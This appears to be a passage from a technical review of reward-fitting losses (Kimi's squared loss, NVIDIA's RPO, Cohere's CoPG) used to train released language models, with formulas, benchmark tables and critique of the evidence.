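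The preference experiments cover a narrow range. Noukhovitch and colleagues varied the delay from 0 to 63 updates on short summaries but tested no reward-fitting loss. Bartoldson and colleagues used such a loss with a learned reward, but took the results for competing methods from runs with different delays and amounts of data. To test whether reward fitting itself makes preference training more tolerant of delay, researchers would have to rerun Noukhovitch and colleagues' sweep using the group loss, PPO and a delay-tolerant policy gradient, with the same reference, penalty and sample age for all three.

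## Reports on released models

The experiments described so far used models built mainly to test a method. Three developers have used reward fitting, or something close to it, in models they released. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, used a squared loss for two models, described in *Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, Du and colleagues, 2025) and *Kimi K2* (2025). The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes NVIDIA's loss. Cohere used CoPG to train Command A, a model for businesses that it released in 2025.

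| Model | Loss | Responses | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi k1.5 | Squared, with the group's mean score as baseline | New each iteration | Correctness of the answer |
| Kimi K2 | Same | New each iteration | Automatic checks and the model's own judgements |
| Nemotron-4 340B | Logistic, on pairs | Fixed dataset from several models | Learned reward model |
| Command A | CoPG, on pairs or larger groups | Fixed datasets and fresh samples | Learned reward model or automatic checks |

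Starling-LM-7B-alpha, the chat model trained with APA, is a smaller example of a released model trained with a related squared loss.

### Kimi: the mean score in place of the normaliser

For each prompt, Moonshot samples K responses from the previous policy π_old and minimises the average of

( r(x,y_i) − r̄(x) − β log(π_θ(y_i|x) / π_old(y_i|x)) )²

where r̄(x) is the mean score of the K responses. (Moonshot writes τ for β.) The previous policy both writes the responses and serves as the reference, so the reference moves at every iteration, as it does in REBEL.

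The exact loss would subtract the soft value, which is at least as high as the mean reward under the reference. APA also uses the mean as an approximation, and in the three-response example with uniform data this moves the policy in the right direction but not far enough. The shortfall does little harm when the next iteration starts from the new policy with new samples. Subtracting the mean of the penalised scores, as AGRO does, would remove the error, but the trainer would need the whole group's log-ratios before computing any gradient.

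Kimi k1.5 has no value network. The Kimi Team argue that a value network could penalise a wrong step in a long chain of reasoning even when the model later corrects it, and they wanted the model to learn from such recoveries.

The responses used to train K2 are nearly on-policy, because generation and training alternate on the same processors and the generator gets new weights before each iteration. The exception is very long tasks, where Moonshot pauses an unfinished response at the end of an iteration and resumes it in the next, so two or more versions of the policy can write parts of the same response. Computing an importance ratio would require the probability of each part under the version that wrote it, while the squared loss requires only the probability of the whole response under the reference.

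Kimi k1.5 also had a length reward that favoured shorter responses, while K2 penalised responses that exceeded a token limit set for each type of task. These terms change the scores that the policy is trained to fit, but do not change the form of the loss. For K2, Moonshot also added an ordinary likelihood term to the loss, computed on hand-selected examples, so that the model would not forget them. With this term, the loss would no longer have the KL-regularised optimum, even with an exact normaliser.

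Moonshot also sampled K2's responses at a high temperature early in training and lowered it later. A high temperature makes unlikely tokens more common. At a temperature of 2, applied to whole responses for simplicity, a policy with probabilities (0.705, 0.260, 0.035) generates the three example responses with frequencies of about (0.546, 0.332, 0.122). The samples are then somewhat off-policy from the first step, unless the trainer computes its probabilities at the same temperature. The group's mean score also falls from 2.32 to 2.15, which moves the baseline further from the soft value.

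### Preferences without a separate reward model

Kimi k1.5 learned from the correctness of its answers, so it is evidence about the loss but not about learning from preferences. K2's training was closer to RLHF. Many of its tasks had checkable answers, but for creative writing and open-ended questions the model judged its own responses. Moonshot first trained it as a judge on a mixture of public and in-house preference data. During reinforcement learning, the judge ranked responses by comparing them in pairs against written criteria. Some criteria were included specifically to prevent the policy from exploiting the judge.

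Reward fitting requires numerical rewards, so a developer who has only a ranking must convert it to scores. Scoring four ranked responses 3, 2, 1 and 0 puts the targets three times as far apart as scoring them 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, which has the same effect as dividing β by three. The choice of scale therefore affects how far the policy moves, as in any method that fits score gaps.

When a policy judges its own responses, the judge may share the policy's mistakes. Moonshot tries to limit this by continuing to train the judge on new responses to problems with checkable answers. According to *Kimi K2*, this grounds the judge's subjective assessments in objective results. It is unclear whether better judgement of mathematics carries over to fiction. A fixed reward model also makes mistakes, but they don't change as the policy changes.

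### Nemotron: a probability in place of a label

NVIDIA's method is the closest of the three to off-policy reward fitting as the theory describes it, because it fits a learned reward model's score gaps on stored pairs. The method is called Reward-aware Preference Optimization (RPO). Let h again be the gap between the two implied rewards and Δr the gap between the two scores. NVIDIA defines RPO with a general measure of distance between h and ηΔr, sets η to 1, and uses

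σ(Δr) log( σ(Δr) / σ(h) ) + (1 − σ(Δr)) log( (1 − σ(Δr)) / (1 − σ(h)) )

This is the KL divergence between two coin flips, one in which the chosen response wins with probability σ(Δr), and one in which it wins with probability σ(h). It is zero when h = Δr, just like the squared loss. Its gradient pushes h up with strength

σ(Δr) − σ(h)

DPO's gradient, averaged over many Bradley–Terry labels, has this form. RPO is therefore DPO with each label replaced by the reward model's predicted win probability, which gives every pair a finite target.

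RPO corrects an overshoot less strongly than the squared loss, particularly when the score gap is wide. For a score gap of 1.5 and an implied gap of 2.25, the squared loss has a residual of −0.75, while the corresponding term in RPO is −0.09. For a score gap of 6 and an implied gap of 9, the squared loss has a residual of −3 and RPO's term is −0.002, so RPO barely corrects the policy on that pair. Near the optimum, RPO weights an error on a pair with equal scores about 100 times as heavily as the same error on a pair whose scores differ by 6. RPO is therefore less sensitive to reward models that exaggerate large differences, but it fits widely separated pairs loosely.

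NVIDIA gives two reasons for moving beyond DPO. First, the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected response fell during training, even when the chosen one was good. Second, DPO kept widening the gap between the two responses even when the rejected one was only slightly worse, so the model unlearned good answers.

### A fixed dataset and a moving reference

Several intermediate models generated the responses in NVIDIA's preference data. For harder examples, NVIDIA sampled all the responses from its best model at the time. This mixture is off-policy, but much of it comes from models related to the one being trained, and the experiments on data sources suggest that such responses are better than text from unrelated models.

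NVIDIA trained the reward model on 10,000 human-annotated examples from HelpSteer2 and used it to rank most of the synthetic pairs. A general language model had ranked the responses in earlier versions of the data. On the hardest chat comparisons in RewardBench, a test of reward models, the reward model was correct 87% of the time and the language model 54%, barely better than guessing. For some mathematics and instruction-following prompts, NVIDIA instead ranked the responses by known answers or automatic checks. RPO's formula still uses the reward model's scores to calculate the gap between two responses, so if the reward model scores a wrong answer above a correct one, the loss as printed would fit the policy to that error.

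NVIDIA ran three rounds of RPO after two stages of supervised training and one of DPO. The first round used the DPO model as its starting point and reference, and each later round used the previous round's model for both. As in REBEL, the rounds compound, so fitting the targets exactly in all three would have tripled the first round's target gap. But NVIDIA describes a single dataset of 300,000 pairs, not new samples for each round.

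The loss also included a supervised term on the chosen responses, with a weight of 0.00001. NVIDIA had added a similar term during DPO to keep the policy from drifting away from the preference data, because the reference policy had not written those responses. Reward fitting on pairs can also allow this drift, since it constrains only the ratio between the two responses' probabilities, not the probabilities themselves.

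The table shows how scores changed from the end of supervised training to the final model.

| Test | Supervised | DPO | RPO, round 1 | RPO, round 2 | RPO, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 7.99 | 7.90 | 8.21 | 8.31 | 8.22 |
| MMLU | 78.3 | 78.4 | 78.5 | 78.6 | 78.7 |
| GSM8K | 87.9 | 88.5 | 91.1 | 91.8 | 92.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 66.5 | 67.1 | 70.7 | 68.3 | 73.2 |
| IFEval, whole prompts | 61.4 | 61.7 | 78.2 | 79.9 | 79.9 |

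The first round of RPO raised every score, including IFEval by 16.5 points. RPO started from a model that had already been trained with DPO. It used 300,000 examples, compared with 160,000 in the DPO stage, and filtered the chosen responses less strictly for quality. There was no control that ran another round of DPO on the 300,000 pairs, so the improvement over DPO could come from the loss, the data or the additional training.

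The two later rounds are less convincing. NVIDIA concludes that the model kept improving, but only MMLU and GSM8K rose in both rounds, and MMLU rose by just 0.1 points each time. MT-Bench rose and then fell. On HumanEval, which has 164 problems, the model solved four fewer and then eight more.

### Command A: one loss for stored and fresh responses

Cohere used CoPG, which Flet-Berliac and colleagues developed, whenever it optimised a reward for Command A. For k responses to a prompt, with penalised scores R_i, the loss is

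(1/(k − 1)) Σ_{i>j} (R_i − R_j)²

With two responses, this loss is the paired squared loss. With more, it is the group loss multiplied by k/(k − 1). It therefore has the same optimum and, unlike Moonshot's version, includes the implied rewards in the mean. The log-ratios in R_i use a reference policy that can differ from the one that generated the responses.

For Command A, Cohere mostly used CoPG on fixed datasets and on fresh samples from the current policy. On fresh samples, CoPG has the same gradient as RLOO, so those runs don't test whether CoPG works on another policy's responses. CoPG can also train from a replay buffer, but this was not its main use.

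For tool use, Cohere first trained the model on example conversations and then applied CoPG offline to preference data, in which at least three annotators voted on each comparison. If Cohere gave every winner one fixed reward and every loser another, this stage was equivalent to IPO.

Elsewhere, Cohere's reward model supplied the scores, and its training labels suit reward fitting unusually well. Cohere labelled the most reliable comparisons 0.999 instead of 1, and reliable ties 0.5. The best-fitting score gap is ln 999, about 6.9, for a label of 0.999 and zero for a tie, but a label of 1 has no finite best gap. The reward model's targets are therefore finite before the policy is trained to fit its scores. The reward model collapsed when Cohere trained it on the same data twice, so Cohere made one pass over about 4 million lower-quality comparisons and then trained on 350,000 better ones.

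Cohere trained Command A with several methods besides CoPG. To teach the model to follow instructions, Cohere tried DPO, IPO and two other preference methods and chose Self-improving Robust Preference Optimisation, which trains a model to improve on its own first answer. Cohere later trained six specialist models by reinforcement learning and merged their weights. In a final stage, it alternated offline preference training with online reinforcement learning until human ratings stopped improving. The final scores reflect all these steps, so they don't show how much CoPG contributed.

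### Reasons for choosing a loss

*Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used CoPG to train a model on ratings from a judge model. It gives several reasons for preferring CoPG to PPO: CoPG needs no value network, uses less memory, and supposedly depends less on tuning. CoPG has no value network by design, and this often saves memory, although REBEL's memory use on long responses shows that the saving can disappear. RLOO shares both advantages. The claim about tuning has little support, because Flet-Berliac and colleagues did not compare CoPG with PPO.

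The same study says that CoPG, unlike most reinforcement learning methods for language models, can use any reward function. This is an advantage over DPO and IPO, which need preferences, but PPO, RLOO and GRPO can also use any numerical reward.

Other developers have trained their models with PPO or GRPO. Tülu 3 used PPO, and DeepCoder used a modified GRPO. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a language model that a company runs on its own hardware. Its developers ran GRPO separately for instruction following, function calling (requesting actions from other software) and general tasks, starting each run from the same supervised model, and then merged the results.

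They had first tried training on several of these tasks at once, but the model got worse at following strict instructions as it improved on the other rewards. Cohere also trained specialists separately and merged them, using CoPG instead of GRPO. Moonshot trained K2 on all its tasks together and added the likelihood term and token limits to keep performance consistent across them. Balancing different rewards was thus a problem both for developers who used clipping and for those who used reward fitting.

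These published choices are also somewhat dated. Moonshot used the squared loss in both Kimi k1.5 (January 2025) and K2 (July 2025), but its later models may use a different one. NVIDIA's software documentation now covers asynchronous GRPO, a clipped method, but that doesn't show how NVIDIA trains its own newer models. Cohere released a successor to Command A, Command A+, in May 2026, and may have trained it with a different recipe.

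### Scale without a matched PPO run

The reports show that these losses work in very large training runs. Nemotron has 340 billion parameters and K2 about a trillion, while the largest model in the controlled comparisons had 35 billion. Unstable updates or excessive memory use could have made the losses fail at this scale, but they did not. Moonshot used the same loss again for K2, which suggests that its engineers were satisfied with it, though keeping a working system is easier than replacing it.

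The only comparison of losses for the Kimi models is with ReST, which trains a model to imitate the best of its own responses. Kimi Team found that models trained with their squared loss learned more from the same number of samples. They attribute the difference to learning from bad responses, which ReST ignores. PPO, RLOO and GRPO also lower the probability of bad responses, so the result is no reason to prefer the squared loss to any of them.

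Comparing the released models with one another can't isolate the effect of the loss. Nemotron scored higher than Llama 3 70B Instruct on Arena-Hard (54.2 to 41.1) but lower on HumanEval (73.2 to 81.7). Nemotron is also almost five times as large, and the two models had different pretraining data, supervised examples and rewards. For a controlled comparison, a developer would have to start two runs from the same supervised model, with the same prompts, reward and computing budget, and tune a clipped baseline as carefully as the reward-fitting run. At the scale of K2, that would mean paying for a second large training run mainly to answer a research question.
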